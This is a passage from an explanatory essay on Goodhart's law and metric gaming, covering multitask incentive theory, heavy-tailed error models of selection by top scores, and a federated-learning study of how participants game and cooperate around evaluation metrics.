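The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general when tasks compete for the same effort. Raising the bonus from $2 to $5 improves the service, but raising it further makes the service worse, even though measured speed keeps increasing. The courier hasn't faked anything, so an audit of delivery times would find them all accurate.

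Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, can be best when important work is hard to measure. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to some people and the rest to others, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort from the rest. Both remedies suit a firm with employees better than a platform that pays for each delivery. A fixed wage also relies on people caring about their work. A courier who got no satisfaction from being careful would put all ten units of effort into speed for even a tiny bonus.

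Randomizing rewards may also reduce gaming and improve effort, according to work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer that Frankel and Kartik cite. If workers don't know which of two tasks will determine their bonus, they have a reason to attend to both. This requires the operator to measure both tasks, so it wouldn't help with care that nobody can see.

In the multitask model, the operator may instead do better by raising the weight. Frankel and Kartik point out that a school that wants students to study might want an exam to count for more, even though the results would then reveal less about students' natural aptitude. The right weight depends on whether the operator uses the signal to find good agents or to change what agents do.

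### When the highest scores belong to worse choices

An operator that picks only the top scorers also has to worry about very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the score as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is an error unrelated to it. Whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among the top scores depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

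If G and X both follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that only the mild, regressional kind of failure occurs. The link between M and G weakens among the highest scores, but very slowly.

If the goal has an upper limit and the errors have a somewhat heavier, exponential tail, the average G stops rising beyond some score. Being more selective then neither helps nor hurts, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the *weak* form of Goodhart's law. In the *strong* form, higher scores within the top group are associated with lower G. This can happen when errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors rare but not extremely rare, and their tail is heavier than the goal's.

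Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and their ratings are accurate except that one in a hundred gets 20 extra points by accident. Products rated between 9 and 10 have an average quality of 9.5. But the top-rated 1% are all products that got the extra points, so their average quality is only 5, and a shop that stocked only those products would do no better than one that picked at random.

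El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective an operator can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the operator should keep about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99 it should keep at least the top 14%, and to pick the top 1% safely it would need 0.99995. Few platform ratings can be that accurate. These limits apply only if the errors have heavy tails, so choosing the top 1% doesn't always go wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users might produce such errors, but they don't measure any on a real platform.

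Errors may also depend on quality, for example when worse sellers buy more reviews. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this. In one of its examples, errors tend to be larger when the value is lower, and selecting higher and higher scores drives the average value to its minimum. In the product example, if the accident happened only to products with a quality below 2, the top 1% would have an average quality of 1, far worse than a random choice.

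Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the average goal keeps rising with the score, even if the goal and the error are related. They call this *benign* because the score becomes less informative at the top but doesn't lead the operator to a worse choice.

Neither paper models deliberate gaming, which could make the tail heavier because someone who finds a loophole may be able to add far more points than chance would. An operator can respond by capping how much any one measurement adds, or by inspecting extreme scores before rewarding them. In the product example, checking every rating above 10 would expose all the accidents.

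### Agents who act together

The table compares the models' assumptions. All except the heavy-tail model deal with agents who respond to a rule, but they differ in how much the operator must know about that response.

| Model | Cost of gaming | What the operator must know | Joint action by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Rises with the square of the points added; differs between agents | How much quality and gaming ability vary, and how they are related | None |
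| Strategic classification (2016) | The same for everyone | The cost and the range of honest features | None |
| Performative prediction | Not specified | Only the data that each rule produces | Possible, if the response changes gradually |
| Multitask | Lost attention to other work | What the agent values | None |
| Heavy-tailed error | No gaming | The shape of the errors | None |
| Kenyan rules | Like the weighted score, with a separate cost for each behaviour | Costs, from an experiment or survey | None |

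A model of individual costs assumes that agents act alone, so it would predict almost no gaming by ride-hailing drivers who log off together. Performative prediction allows for such groups, but only if a small change in the rule leads to a small change in behaviour. Drivers may not meet this condition, because a slight rise in the possible surge could lead them all to log off. The price floor proposed for ride-hailing targets coordinated gaming, whereas the self-reported baseline for electricity customers is vulnerable to it.

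*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly models groups of participants. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared AI model without exchanging their data, and a central server evaluates their contributions. A participant can improve the model or merely its own measured results. The paper's *price of gaming* is the loss in the model's real usefulness when a given share of participants game the metric. Its *price of cooperation* measures the net effect of groups, because participants who work together may share useful data or help each other game the metric.

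Penalties need to be high enough to deter gaming, but not so high that they also discourage useful cooperation. Kim and colleagues suggest combining public tests with private ones and directing a limited number of audits towards the participants with the most opportunity to game. They prove that a simple way of allocating audits achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

Their simulations, including one in which participants jointly train a model to recognize pictures of clothing, fit the predictions. This is weak evidence about real organizations, because the simulated participants could game and cooperate only in the ways the researchers had programmed. The Kenyan experiment paid individuals to game a rule. A stronger test would be to pay groups whose members can talk to each other to do the same, and measure how much more they achieve together.
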